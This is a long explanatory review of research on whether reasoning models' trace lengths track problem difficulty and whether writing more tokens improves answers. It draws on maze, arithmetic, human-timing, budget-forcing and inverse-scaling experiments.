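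Models trained on a mix of the two kinds of trace did worse than models trained on either kind alone. With 50,000 training mazes, accuracy fell when a small share of the traces were swapped, but recovered when all of them were. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that the traces' consistency matters more than their meaning. They speculate that the trace tokens act as an addition to the prompt, making a correct answer more likely.

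### What changed after training on answers

Palod and colleagues trained their models only by imitation, without reinforcement learning, and Valmeekam and colleagues appear to have used the same kind of model in their length tests. These models learned their trace lengths by copying A*, so the correlations can't test the critics' argument about final-answer rewards.

Valmeekam and colleagues added a GRPO stage on 10,000 new mazes and tracked accuracy and trace validity. The table shows each model's results on the type of maze it trained on. Validity is the share of correct answers that came with a fully valid trace.

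| Training mazes | Traces in training | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Validity before | Validity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | correct | 79.9% | 89.6% | 97.1% | 98.2% |
| Wilson | swapped | 83.3% | 99.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Searchformer-style | correct | 56.2% | 89.1% | 81.1% | 43.4% |
| Searchformer-style | swapped | 89.1% | 98.5% | 0% | 0% |

Accuracy rose in all four models, whatever their traces looked like. In the third model, trace validity fell by almost half. Newly solved mazes with invalid traces could explain some of that drop, but not all of it, because the share of all mazes with both a correct path and a valid trace also fell, from about 46% to 39%. After GRPO, the model made fewer formatting errors but more often closed cells it had never put on the open list, so it was skipping steps of A*'s bookkeeping.

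Validity is a strict measure, since one bad operation fails the whole trace. If a model has one chance in a thousand of an error at each operation, only 61% of its 500-operation traces will pass. A fall to 43.4% therefore doesn't show that most of the operations were invalid. The fall is consistent with a reward that depends only on the answer.

The obvious next step is to compare trace length with A*'s operation count before and after GRPO. This would directly test whether rewarding final answers strengthens or weakens the relationship between trace length and the amount of search. Valmeekam and colleagues had the models needed for this test, but they report only accuracy and validity.

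### Searchformer and shorter searches

Lehnert and colleagues had already shown that a model doesn't need as many operations as A*. They worked partly with Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto docks. Their A* broke ties at random, so it could produce many different traces for the same puzzle. A model that imitated it also learned to produce different traces, which were on average about as long as A*'s.

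They then had the model write 32 traces for each training puzzle. If the shortest one that reached an optimal solution was shorter than the original trace, they replaced the original with it in the training set. They then trained the model further on the new set. After three rounds, they called the model Searchformer. On test puzzles that it solved optimally, its traces were 26.8% shorter than A*'s. The share of puzzles solved optimally rose from 90.8% to 93.7%.

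A*'s count is therefore a poor guide to how many tokens a trained model needs, even when the model learned from A*. A model that wrote less than A* on some mazes could be saving tokens sensibly but would still deviate from the line that Palod and colleagues drew through their plots. They also suspect that methods for shortening traces rest on a flawed premise, because length doesn't reliably indicate thinking. But Searchformer's shorter traces saved computation without reducing accuracy, which is useful whether or not the tokens count as thinking.

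### The same test with arithmetic

Three members of the ASU group worked on a follow-up that used a different kind of problem. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used computer-generated word problems in which quantities depend on one another, so that a program can check each step of a solution. They trained models of 124 million parameters from scratch on problems that need up to 15 operations. Besides swapping traces at random, they tried swapping only between problems with the same number of operations, which gave each problem a trace of the right length but with the wrong content.

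| Traces in training | 15 operations or fewer | exactly 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% |
| swapped at random | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% |
| swapped, same number of operations | 81.4% | 19.2% | 16.1% |
| none | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% |

A model that always answered zero would score about 15%, so the last three rows show almost no ability at 20 operations. Here, swapped traces were slightly worse than no trace, the opposite of the result with the small maze models. Matching the length made no difference. On problems with many dependent steps, only a trace with the right content helped, as expected from the theory of depth.

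Puduppully and colleagues suggest that mazes behave differently because an unfamiliar maze changes the layout within a grid of fixed size, while a longer arithmetic problem needs more steps in sequence. The form of the answer probably matters too. A maze answer is a path that the model writes one cell at a time, so it can do sequential work while answering. The arithmetic answer is a single number, so any sequential work that doesn't fit in the model's layers has to happen in the trace.

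The arithmetic models also give some evidence on whether a trace includes only the steps a question needs. In training, the question always concerned the last quantity in the chain of calculations. Puduppully and colleagues then asked about an earlier quantity, leaving the rest of the problem unchanged. On problems built with 20 operations, the share of correct answers with at least one unnecessary step rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and in versions with more irrelevant information it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. They interpret this as a sign that the model had learned to compute toward the end of the chain rather than select what the question needed. But even with more irrelevant information, over 90% of the correct answers had no unnecessary steps, although the model had never trained on this kind of question, so the results are better evidence that it fits the trace to the problem than their interpretation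 allows.

Training data had a much larger effect. When every training trace calculated all the quantities in the problem, needed or not, the model also calculated about 2.5 unnecessary quantities per trace on 15-operation problems.

### From small models to large ones

Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the swapping experiment on Qwen3-8B-Base, a language model with ordinary pretraining. They fine-tuned it on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with the A* traces written as English sentences. They describe the results as largely consistent with those from the small models, but the results differ on one important point.

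| Fine-tuning | Wilson | Kruskal | DFS | Drunkard | Searchformer-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| paths only | 99.7% | 98.5% | 78.2% | 61.5% | 0.2% |
| correct traces | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 53.4% | 6.0% |
| swapped traces | 98.0% | 98.2% | 76.6% | 38.1% | 0.7% |

This model did about as well with no trace as with swapped traces, and on the Drunkard mazes it did much better with no trace. On DFS mazes, correct traces raised its score by 21 points over paths alone and by 23 points over swapped traces. Valmeekam and colleagues note that Qwen may have learned to solve mazes during pretraining and only needed to learn the answer format. That would explain the high scores without traces, but not the advantage of correct traces over swapped ones. Trace content seems to have mattered more for the larger, pretrained model than for the small ones.

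The finding that some correct answers come with invalid traces has held up more widely. Valmeekam and colleagues found it in Lehnert and colleagues' original models, with 15 to 175 million parameters, and Puduppully and colleagues found it in arithmetic, where 31.6% of correct answers to the longest problems had an invalid trace. The length result has had no comparable test. The Qwen3-8B experiment reports accuracy and validity but does not report the correlation between trace length and amount of search.

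Every researcher Quanta Magazine spoke to, on either side of the debate, accepted that negative results from smaller open models may not carry over to the newest ones. This concern applies especially to the maze model, which was trained on only one kind of maze and failed when a grid had a few loops. A large model has trained on so much that very few ordinary questions are as unfamiliar to it. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told the magazine that he would put critical "scientific" papers from the summer of 2025 in "big, big air quotes", but his specific objection doesn't address the maze experiments. It was to a study by Apple researchers, whose results he blamed on a training quirk in models that are now obsolete.

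## Whether large models write more on harder problems

Most questions people ask a large model have no measure of difficulty equivalent to A*'s operation count. Researchers have therefore compared trace length with the time humans take to solve a problem, or built artificial tasks whose difficulty they can adjust.

### Trace length and human solving time

De Varda and colleagues at MIT published *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* in November 2025. An early version covered four kinds of reasoning, and the final one has seven tasks: arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, judging whether statements are consistent, ordering items from pairwise comparisons, intuitive judgments about causes in short stories, and ARC, in which the solver must infer a rule from pairs of colored grids and apply it to a new grid. According to MIT News' *The cost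 of thinking*, the researchers timed people to the millisecond but counted the models' tokens, because a model's running time depends too much on its hardware.

*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) compares the length of models' reasoning traces with the time people take on the same problems. For DeepSeek's R1, the correlation within tasks averaged 0.57, so R1 tended to write more on the problems that people found slower. Across tasks, the correlation between average human time and average trace length was 0.97. Arithmetic took people the least time and had the shortest traces, while ARC took the most time and had the longest traces.

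The 0.97 is less impressive than it looks, because it rests on seven points and the seven tasks differ in much besides difficulty. Hu and Wang left ARC out of their own experiment, and among the remaining tasks, the intuitive judgments took people the most time and models the most tokens. These are clearly not the hardest problems on the list. Each one is a short story that a person has to read and a model may restate, so the length of the question probably accounts for part of the match between human time and token count.

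The 0.57 correlation is better evidence, since problems within a task resemble one another more. It means that human time accounts for about a third of the variation in trace length, but it is an average over very different tasks. Wang reanalyzed the data on 400 ARC puzzles and found rank correlations of only 0.16 to 0.30 for five reasoning models. The human averages there come from about ten attempts per puzzle, and that much noise would lower the measured correlation even if the underlying relationship were close.

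Wang's figures give some evidence that grid size doesn't explain why reasoning models write more on the ARC puzzles that take people longer. People have to draw the answer grid, so a large grid could slow them down and lengthen a model's output even if the puzzle were easy. DeepSeek-V3, a model without reasoning training, provides a rough check because Wang counted its whole output, including the answer. If grid size were the explanation, V3's output length should also have risen with human time, but the correlation was −0.05.

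### The exchange of letters

PNAS, the journal that published the study, later printed three critical letters and a reply to each. In the most detailed letter, *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) took 12 sums from the original study, some with one-digit and some with two-digit numbers. People took longer over the two-digit sums, but gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, wrote about the same number of tokens for both.

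Vankov and colleagues suggest that the wider correlations may come from the models' training data. Harder problems in that data come with longer demonstrations, so reasoning models may be reproducing that pattern "rather than allocating additional computation in response to difficulty".

This explanation of the correlation is reasonable, but it doesn't fully replace difficulty tracking. Whatever the source of the habit, a model has to detect some feature of a new hard problem that correlates with difficulty in order to write a longer trace. The explanation also predicts that models trained to imitate reasoning traces should learn the same pattern, but an earlier experiment that Hu and Wang describe suggests that they learn it only partly. Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning had an average correlation of 0.64 with human times, while models trained by imitation kept the long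 format but had a correlation of only 0.34.

The other two letters concern what the correlation means. In Hu and Wang's summary, Dujmović compared people and models to a bird and a car, which can behave similarly but work differently. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were describing a regularity in effort, not a shared algorithm. Y. Hu objected that a trace may work as "performative scaffolding", which shapes the tokens that follow without recording the real computation. De Varda and colleagues answered that a trace's length can match the effort of human thinking even if the trace isn't an accurate record. De Varda had already told MIT News that the traces often contain errors and nonsense, and that the actual computation is probably not in language. The two sides therefore disagree less on this point than the letters suggest, and neither objection is a reason to doubt the correlation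 itself.

In their reply to Vankov and colleagues, De Varda and colleagues examined finer contrasts within arithmetic. Hu and Wang repeated these contrasts on gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. They compared subtraction with addition, sums that need a carry with sums that don't, three numbers with two, and two digits with one. They tested each contrast on both models, with problems in digits and in words, at three effort settings, for a total of 48 comparisons. The models wrote more on the harder version in 47 of them.

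That count overstates the evidence because the effort setting hardly changed trace length in arithmetic, so the 48 comparisons are close to being 16 comparisons made three times. Still, all 16 comparisons at the low setting went the same way, which is very unlikely by chance. This result is also compatible with what Vankov and colleagues saw, if the second digit adds only a few tokens. The one exception among the 48 was in fact a comparison of one digit with two, where gpt-oss-20b showed no difference on problems in words.

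People took significantly longer on problems with a carry when the problems were in digits (p = .007) but not when they were in words (p = .26). The larger model also wrote significantly more for a carry in digits at all three settings, while the smaller model did not match the human pattern as well. Hu and Wang argue that a general habit of wordiness would not produce such a specific pattern. That is true of a habit that adds the same amount to every answer, but a habit of writing out each step of school arithmetic could produce the pattern, because a carry is an extra step to write.

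### What the effort setting changed

In their main experiment, Hu and Wang tested whether the match with human times depends on the effort a user requests. They gave the two gpt-oss models six of De Varda's tasks at low, medium and high effort, and for each task correlated the logarithm of trace length with the logarithm of human time.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation across tasks | 0.893 | 0.887 | 0.892 |
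| Average within tasks (transformed correlation) | 0.570 | 0.567 | 0.562 |

Within single tasks, the correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.91, and all were statistically significant. The effort setting made no visible difference to them. Hu and Wang also computed Bayes factors, which measure how strongly data favor one hypothesis over another. These were 0.41 to 0.43, where 1 is neutral and a value below one-third would be moderate evidence that effort has no effect. Hu and Wang acknowledge that these results are inconclusive.

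Hu and Wang wrote in their methods that an unchanged correlation would be "uninformative" if effort failed to change trace length. Average length in arithmetic was practically identical at low and high effort, and on the other tasks the changes were small compared with the differences between tasks. By their own standard, the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when a model writes more.

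A strong effect on length might not have changed the correlations. If high effort had doubled the length of every trace, each logarithm would have risen by log 2 and the correlation would have stayed the same. This test can detect a change in how tokens are distributed across problems, but not a change in their total number.

Hu and Wang still infer from the failed manipulation that the effort setting caps length, while training fixes how the model distributes tokens below that cap. The drop in the match with human times from 0.64 to 0.34 under imitation is consistent with this, because there the kind of training changed. They compare the models to a skilled person who approaches a problem in much the same way when given more time.

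The inference is plausible for these two models, but behavior that is "fixed in training" can still be adaptive. Training fixes a rule for continuing or stopping, and that rule can respond to the problem. The weights of Graves's networks were also fixed after training, yet the networks made more updates on longer strings of digits. The experiment suggests only that a user can't easily change the rule with the effort setting in gpt-oss.

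### Tasks with adjustable difficulty

Researchers who compare models with human times are limited to the difficulty of the psychologists' test items. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (Hu, Roshan and Varma, 2026) uses generated problems instead. Each problem lists several on-off variables and the results of several trials, and states a logical rule such as AND. The output depends on only two of the variables, and the model has to identify them.

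The rule affects how fast the trials narrow down the possibilities. With 16 variables there are 120 possible pairs. Suppose that in one trial 8 variables are on, 8 are off, and the output is on. If the rule is AND, both members of the pair must be on, which leaves 28 pairs. If the rule is XOR, exactly one must be on, which leaves 64. The question and the answer are the same length under both rules.

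The length of R1's output, measured in characters, grew roughly linearly with the number of variables and with the number of trials. It was longer and grew faster for XOR and its negation, XNOR, than for the other rules. If a model wrote out a check of every pair of variables, its output would grow faster than linearly, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of variables.

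A second language model classified the methods in the traces, agreeing with human labels on 86% of a test set. The models mostly tested pairs one by one when there were few variables, but tended to go through the trials and rule out pairs when there were more. Qwen, one of the two model families, hardly ever used this second method for XOR and XNOR, where each trial rules out fewer pairs.

Hu and colleagues conclude that models weigh the benefits of computation against the resources it uses, without being rewarded for doing so. Their data support a weaker claim. R1 was almost always right under every rule, so the experiment doesn't show whether it could have succeeded with half the text. They also raise another possible explanation, that long traces reflect the limits of attention in keeping track of many intermediate facts. Those limits would still be a reason to write more on these problems,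 but the model wouldn't need to weigh benefits against resources.

The ordinary chat models in the study, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Instruct, changed methods in much the same way as the reasoning models, so models seem to have some sensitivity to the problem even without reasoning training. V3 was less accurate than R1 on the XOR rules as the number of variables grew, and when it had to answer immediately, it failed almost as soon as the number began to grow.

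Visual search shows a similar contrast. People easily find a red bar among green ones however many bars there are, but they take longer to find a red vertical bar among red horizontal and green vertical ones as bars are added. In a June 2026 experiment with vision-language models, the number of reasoning tokens stayed flat for the first kind of search and rose with the number of items for the second. A check with different image resolutions ruled out the explanation that the models merely had trouble seeing small shapes.

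One result was the reverse of the human pattern. People need more time per item when the target is missing, because they have to check every item before they can say so. The models' token counts rose more steeply with the number of items when the target was present. Another model, which can choose whether to reason before answering, wrote no reasoning on the detection tasks, and its accuracy dropped sharply as they got harder.

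### Other reasons for a longer trace

A harder problem often has a longer statement, a longer answer and more steps to write down, and it may be less familiar. Any of these could lengthen a trace. Comparisons of easy and hard problems differ widely in how many of these factors they hold constant.

| Comparison | Question length | Answer length | What still differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages for different tasks (De Varda and colleagues) | varies | varies | almost everything |
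| Sums with and without a carry (Hu and Wang) | similar | similar | one step of working |
| XOR and AND, same table of trials (Hu and colleagues) | same | same | how much each trial rules out, and probably familiarity |
| Counting ones and finding the largest number, same input size (Tomlinson and colleagues) | similar | short in both | whether theory requires a growing trace |

The last three rows make it unlikely that large models simply write more after longer questions. Answer length isn't a good general explanation either, because the answers in those comparisons are a number, a pair of variables or a word.

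The number of written steps is harder to deal with, because on these tasks a harder problem is mostly one with more steps. A model that has learned to write one line per step will produce longer traces on these problems without any judgment about what the problem needs. If the steps depend on one another, those lines can still be exactly the computation the problem requires, as in the cups example. But the trace is just as long when the model could have done the steps in its layers and wrote them out only because it had learned to, so we can't tell the two cases apart by length.

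Of all the factors, these studies control familiarity least. Nobody outside the companies knows what most large models trained on, so researchers can't measure how far a test problem is from the training data. Some of the human test sets had been public for years. Randomly generated tables rule out a remembered answer, but AND is a far more common idea than XOR in ordinary text, which might partly explain the longer traces for XOR. Palod and colleagues' suggestion that trace length follows distance from the training data therefore remains open for large models. But it doesn't easily explain why traces grow steadily with the number of variables, or why a carry matters more in digits than in words.

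### Long traces on easy questions

Vankov and colleagues also printed a trace from Qwen3-32B as an example of a model writing a lot when there is little to work out. Hu and Wang describe similar cases, in which models write long traces for questions as trivial as 2 + 2, and attribute them to a minimum length that a model reaches even when there is nothing to work out.

A model's response length could track difficulty perfectly even if it had a minimum. Suppose a model writes 150 tokens of preamble and then 100 tokens per step. It uses 250 tokens on a one-step sum and 2,150 on a 20-step problem, so the correlation between steps and length is exactly 1. If the model could have answered the sum at once, all 250 tokens were unnecessary. Excess length on easy questions is therefore evidence that the model doesn't allocate tokens usefully, but it is evidence against tracking only if easy questions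 get more tokens than hard ones.

The Decoder, a technology news site, describes research in which reasoning models think longer on simple tasks than on difficult ones and do worse on them. It names OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples of such models. The researchers propose a law that effort should grow in proportion to difficulty. This is a clear enough standard for judging whether effort tracks difficulty, but it would be a poor rule for allocating tokens because it gives the most to problems that the model can't solve.

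It is easier to measure how much of a trace a model could do without by examining the model's internal activations. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* used probes, small classifiers that read these activations, to detect when the model had settled on its final answer but kept writing. How often this happened depended on the difficulty of the task. In the best case, ending the trace early saved 68% of the tokens with very little loss of accuracy.

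The finding that models write too much on trivial questions is mainly about models from 2024 and 2025, and it may not apply well to newer ones that can skip the trace. In the visual search experiment, a 2026 model failed in the opposite way and wrote no trace where some reasoning would probably have helped.

### Traces that shorten past the point of failure

*The Illusion of Thinking*, the 2025 Apple study by Shojaee and colleagues that Bubeck dismissed, tested models on planning puzzles that the experimenters could make steadily larger. On small puzzles, ordinary models did about as well as reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning models were clearly better. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to zero. The reasoning models' traces became shorter as the puzzles approached that size, even though the puzzles were getting harder.

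Critics answered within weeks. Opus and Lawsen attributed the collapse in accuracy to limits on how much the models could output and to puzzles that had no solution, according to a summary quoted in *Illusions of Illusions of Reasoning* (2025), a blog post on the exchange.

The first objection is strong for puzzles whose answer is a list of moves, because the list can be very long even when the puzzle isn't difficult in any other sense. In the Tower of Hanoi, moving n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 1,023 moves for 10 disks and 32,767 for 15. At ten tokens per move, the answer for 15 disks would take more than 300,000 tokens, even if the model used the simple rule that generates it.

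Neither objection fully explains the shorter traces. A model that runs out of room should have a long trace. The limit could shorten the trace only if the model gave up on listing the moves and, for example, stated the general rule instead. A puzzle with no solution might also get a short trace that correctly says so, which a grader expecting a list of moves would mark wrong. But that applies only to the unsolvable puzzles.

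Shortening of this kind would clearly depart from difficulty tracking, but it is a fault only if more tokens would have helped. A short trace is the better choice if the model had no chance at any length, as with the unsolvable problem in the worked example, but the model stopped too soon if another 10,000 tokens would have led to the answer. Counting tokens at each puzzle size can't distinguish these cases.

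The 2026 experiments hardly test for this effect. Tomlinson and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's token counts kept rising up to their largest inputs, but the model was almost always right even on those. R1 was near-perfect on the problems with hidden pairs, and the reasoning models in De Varda's data made almost no mistakes on arithmetic. Repeating the Apple result with a current model would require puzzles that go past the difficulty at which it starts to fail, all of them solvable and with short answers.

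### Tracking without a gain in accuracy

Large models tend to write more on harder problems, within the range they can handle. This pattern appears in several model families, whether difficulty is measured by how long people take or by artificial measures, and the better-controlled comparisons show that question length alone doesn't explain it. But the relationship is far from exact, with correlations within tasks ranging from weak to strong. Models can write too much on easy questions and may write less on very hard questions than on moderately hard ones.

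Vankov and colleagues' other experiment shows why this doesn't settle whether the tokens are useful. They ran gpt-oss-120b on six of the tasks at several effort settings, including one that removed the trace. Accuracy hardly changed on five of the six. They took this as evidence against the link with human reasoning, arguing that fewer tokens should have led to worse answers if the correlation reflected a shared process.

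This objection fails against difficulty tracking, which doesn't require the extra tokens to help. It is much stronger against useful allocation, because it suggests that on five tasks trace length followed human solving time while the traces contributed little to the answers. But the low, medium and high settings barely changed trace length in Hu and Wang's tests, so the objection rests mostly on the setting with no trace, where a model can still do some of its working in the visible answer.

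The tasks may also be too easy to show a benefit. Psychologists designed most of them for people to solve in seconds or minutes, and a model that can get nearly all the answers right immediately has little to gain from a trace. The written steps clearly mattered on the problems with hidden pairs, which V3 failed without writing out its working. The same relationship between length and difficulty can therefore appear whether the tokens are essential or almost useless, and comparing different problems doesn't show which is the case. Wang found a sign of the difference in the ARC data, where people and models agreed to some extent on which puzzles took longer, but the models' longer attempts at a given puzzle failed more often.

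## Whether writing more on the same problem improves the answer

Wrong answers tend to come with longer traces. Fatemi and colleagues measured the average number of tokens in correct and incorrect responses from two small models trained to imitate R1 and two models that don't write long reasoning traces.

| Model | MATH-500, correct | MATH-500, incorrect | AIME 2024, correct | AIME 2024, incorrect |
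|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 3,518 | 11,519 | 7,462 | 14,269 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3,204 | 10,436 | 6,953 | 14,576 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 477 | 815 | 779 | 989 |
| Phi-4 | 529 | 1,107 | 932 | 1,333 |

On MATH-500, the 7B model's wrong responses were more than three times as long as its correct ones, although only 142 of the 2,000 were wrong. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern across six mathematics benchmarks. Responses near the 32,000-token limit were almost always wrong, but longer responses were also more often wrong among those that finished well before the limit.

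Fatemi and colleagues suggest that a longer response has more chances to reach a dead end, such as endless repetition, after which a correct answer is unlikely. Their averages can't show this, because they combine responses to different problems.

### What pooling does to the averages

Suppose a model writes 3,000 tokens every time it attempts an easy problem and is right 95% of the time. On a hard problem, it always writes 12,000 tokens and is right 40% of the time. Over 100 attempts at each, the model's correct answers average 5,667 tokens and its wrong ones 11,308. The wrong answers are about twice as long on average, even though right and wrong attempts at the same problem are the same length.

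The pattern also appears in non-reasoning models. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tests how well length separates right from wrong responses, using a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. On MATH-500, the score averaged 0.872 for reasoning models and 0.878 for non-reasoning models. The paper attributes these scores to length tracking difficulty, which varies widely on that benchmark. On multiple-choice tests, where response length varies little, the score fell as low as 0.521.

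Length limits add to the drop in accuracy on longer traces. When Zhou and colleagues capped the 1.5B model at 4,096 tokens, its accuracy fell by 9.1 points for every additional 512 tokens in a trace. Among the traces that ended on their own, it fell by only 2.4 points.

Some researchers still draw causal conclusions from data pooled across problems. *Know When to Stop* (2026) reports that the accuracy of Nemotron-4B on AIME 2024 falls steadily as responses get longer, and takes this to confirm that the added computation is "largely unproductive". The experiment had 32 traces for each problem, but the length comparison pools all 960, so the long ones probably came mostly from the hard problems.

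The pooled pattern also differs between models. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorts MATH-500 responses into ten groups by length. Accuracy fell with length for R1 and the models distilled from it, but hardly at all for Qwen3-30B-Thinking, which got 84.4% of its longest tenth of responses right. If that model also writes more on harder problems, it must have solved them nearly as often as the easy ones, and the extra tokens may partly explain why.

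### Repeated attempts at one problem

Comparing many responses to the same problem controls for its difficulty. In *Re²*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) drew 128 responses per problem from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AMC 2023, an American mathematics competition, and from a small reasoning model, DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, on AIME 2025. Longer responses to the same problem were less accurate, whether the problem was easy or hard for the model.

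So difficulty doesn't explain the whole pattern. But the model chose when to stop, which alone can make long attempts less accurate than short ones even when writing more helps. Suppose a model searches in blocks of 1,000 tokens, each with a 20% chance of finding the solution. It stops when it finds one, and after ten blocks it gives up and guesses wrong. Every trace that ends before the tenth block is correct, while only 20% of those that reach it are. Yet a 5,000-token limit would reduce the share of attempts that succeed from 89% to 67%.

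The within-problem correlation therefore has two possible explanations. Writing more may cause errors, for instance because every step is another chance to make one. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes work by Wu and colleagues, who use accumulating errors to explain why accuracy curves rise at first and then fall. Alternatively, a model that has already gone wrong may keep writing because nothing it tries works.

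Wang and colleagues favor the explanation that a long response is a sign the model is already in trouble. When they examined long responses, they usually found an early mistake, such as a wrong approach or too much analysis of the problem's assumptions. To test this, they cut wrong responses off after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of their length, had the model continue from there, and compared its accuracy with starting afresh. For most wrong responses, accuracy had already dropped substantially after the first 20%. Text that short shouldn't do much harm through its length alone, so the likelier cause is its content.

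Two features of the design exaggerate the result somewhat. The researchers recorded the earliest cut at which accuracy fell by more than a set threshold, so a chance dip at the 20% cut counts as an early failure even if accuracy is higher at later cuts. They also found larger drops at later cuts, but by the 80% cut a wrong response may already contain its wrong answer. Still, if the early text didn't matter, continuing from it would on average work as well as starting again.

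### People give up, models persist

Han-yu Wang compared people's and reasoning models' successful and failed attempts at the same ARC puzzles. People's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, but the models' failed traces were about 26% longer than their successful ones. The estimates for a set of intuitive judgments about short stories were in the same directions.

Among failed human attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits to the answer grid and the slowest quarter had a median of 79. Some people evidently gave up early, which makes human failures short, while a model that keeps searching until it finds something has long failures. The opposite signs therefore seem to reflect when people and models stop, and they are compatible with more work helping both. Failed model traces on ARC also contained more hedging words such as "wait" and "hmm" than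 successful traces of the same length, which fits the interpretation that the model was having trouble.

Each model attempted each puzzle only once, so a right and a wrong trace for the same puzzle come from different models. The result also didn't hold on every task. On a set of relational reasoning problems, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analyzed the groups separately, but a joint analysis of the shared problems reversed this for the models. Each model made only five to eight errors, so neither estimate for them is very reliable.

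### Making a model continue

An experimenter can vary a trace's length independently of whether the model is having trouble by overriding its decision to stop. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a crude method for this called budget forcing. To lengthen a trace, a program adds the word "Wait" when the model would otherwise stop, so that the model continues. To shorten a trace, the program ends the thinking and asks for the answer.

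Forced continuation raised the AIME 2024 score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, fine-tuned on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces, from 50% to 57%. The exam has only 30 problems, so the model solved two more. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which revisits the method, suggests varying the added word or making the sampling more random to avoid repetitive loops.

Later results are less encouraging. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, tried the same thing on a version of Qwen3.5-4B that they had trained with a limit of 4,000 tokens per response. They deleted its answer, added "Wait", and repeated this up to four times. The model wrote about 2,600 more tokens per problem. Its accuracy didn't change on AIME, but rose 2.7 points on graduate-level science questions and 5.0 points on programming problems. A model that has already finished its argument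 may use the extra tokens mainly to repeat it, which would explain why adding "Wait" helped so little.

Forced continuation changes the text as well as its length, so Zhou and colleagues tested ordinary continuation. They chose 379 points at which the 1.5B R1 model would have answered correctly if stopped, without considering how the trace later ended. They then let the model continue four times from each point. Accuracy fell from 100% to 96.4%. All four continuations kept the correct answer at 348 of the points.

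The losses were concentrated in a few problems. Twelve of the 379 original traces had ended wrong, and new continuations from those twelve points kept the right answer only 47.9% of the time, compared with 98.0% elsewhere. If every token carried a similar risk of losing the right answer, the losses would be spread more evenly. Something about these problems seems to make the model more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one.

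Writing more tokens can also help a model recover from a misleading sentence. At 90 of the points, Zhou and colleagues inserted a sentence announcing an earlier error and proposing a wrong answer. The model was right 32.2% of the time when they stopped it immediately afterwards and 93.6% of the time when they let it continue, almost the same as without the inserted sentence.

A model that has reached a wrong answer often keeps it even after writing more. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) stopped Qwen3-14B at points where its current answer was wrong. When asked to answer again at once, it corrected 20% to 30% of these answers, depending on the test. When it continued at length, it corrected 27% to 38%, but kept the same wrong answer in roughly a third to a half of cases. Continuing gives a modest gain on wrong answers and a small loss on right ones,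 so it should help most early in a trace, when more answers are still wrong.

### Tasks on which accuracy falls

Some tasks clearly show that writing more can make the answer worse. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) deliberately built such tasks for *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. One begins with a statement such as "You have an apple and an orange", adds irrelevant probability puzzles or Python code, and asks how many fruits there are, to which the answer is always 2.

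They varied length in two ways. In the controlled setup, they asked for a larger or smaller reasoning budget. In the natural setup, they set no budget, sampled five responses to each question, and ranked them from shortest to longest. Every question contributes one response to each rank, which controls for difficulty, but the length of each response still depends on when the model stops.

On questions with mathematical distractors, Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right after little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% in both setups as its traces grew longer. Because accuracy also fell when the researchers asked for more reasoning, the difficulty of the questions can't fully explain the drop. In their traces, models tended to work through everything in the prompt, and they sometimes considered the simple answer before returning to the distractors.

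R1's accuracy with five distractors fell from 70% among its shortest responses to 30% among its longest, but only in the natural setup. On logic puzzles with many interlocking clues, accuracy also fell with length for most of the nine models in the natural setup. In the controlled setup, it rose for several of them, including Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, and showed no clear trend for most of the others. We would expect this if being stuck makes models write longer traces, while a larger budget helps or at least doesn't hurt. Gema and colleagues conclude that all the models struggle to stay focused on these puzzles when they reason longer, but the controlled results give little support for that.

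The controlled setup has a weakness too, since asking a model to "think harder" may change how it approaches a question as well as how much it writes. The tasks are also unusual by design. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, the same researchers found that accuracy stayed high as reasoning grew longer. In a task that involved predicting students' grades, longer reasoning led some models to rely on plausible but irrelevant features, but adding a few worked examples to the prompt largely corrected this.

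### Accuracy at a fixed token budget

Some studies limit the same model to different numbers of tokens, much like Wang's proposed experiment with randomly assigned budgets. Zavidnyi and colleagues did this with Qwen3.5-4B, before training it themselves, on 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME.

| Token limit | 2k | 4k | 8k | 16k | 32k | 64k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.0% | 0.3% | 9.2% | 34.2% | 65.4% | 78.8% |
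| Responses cut off | 100% | 100% | 95% | 67% | 33% | 7% |

Accuracy closely follows the share of responses that finish, so it could rise with the token limit only because a model scores nothing until it writes down an answer. To check, the researchers stopped the model at the limit and made it answer. At 4,000 tokens, this raised accuracy by only 8.9 points on AIME but by 56.2 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

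On AIME, then, the model usually didn't have the answer at 4,000 tokens, and the later tokens helped find it. The model often did have an answer by that point on the science questions, but those are multiple choice with four options, so guessing alone would be right about a quarter of the time.

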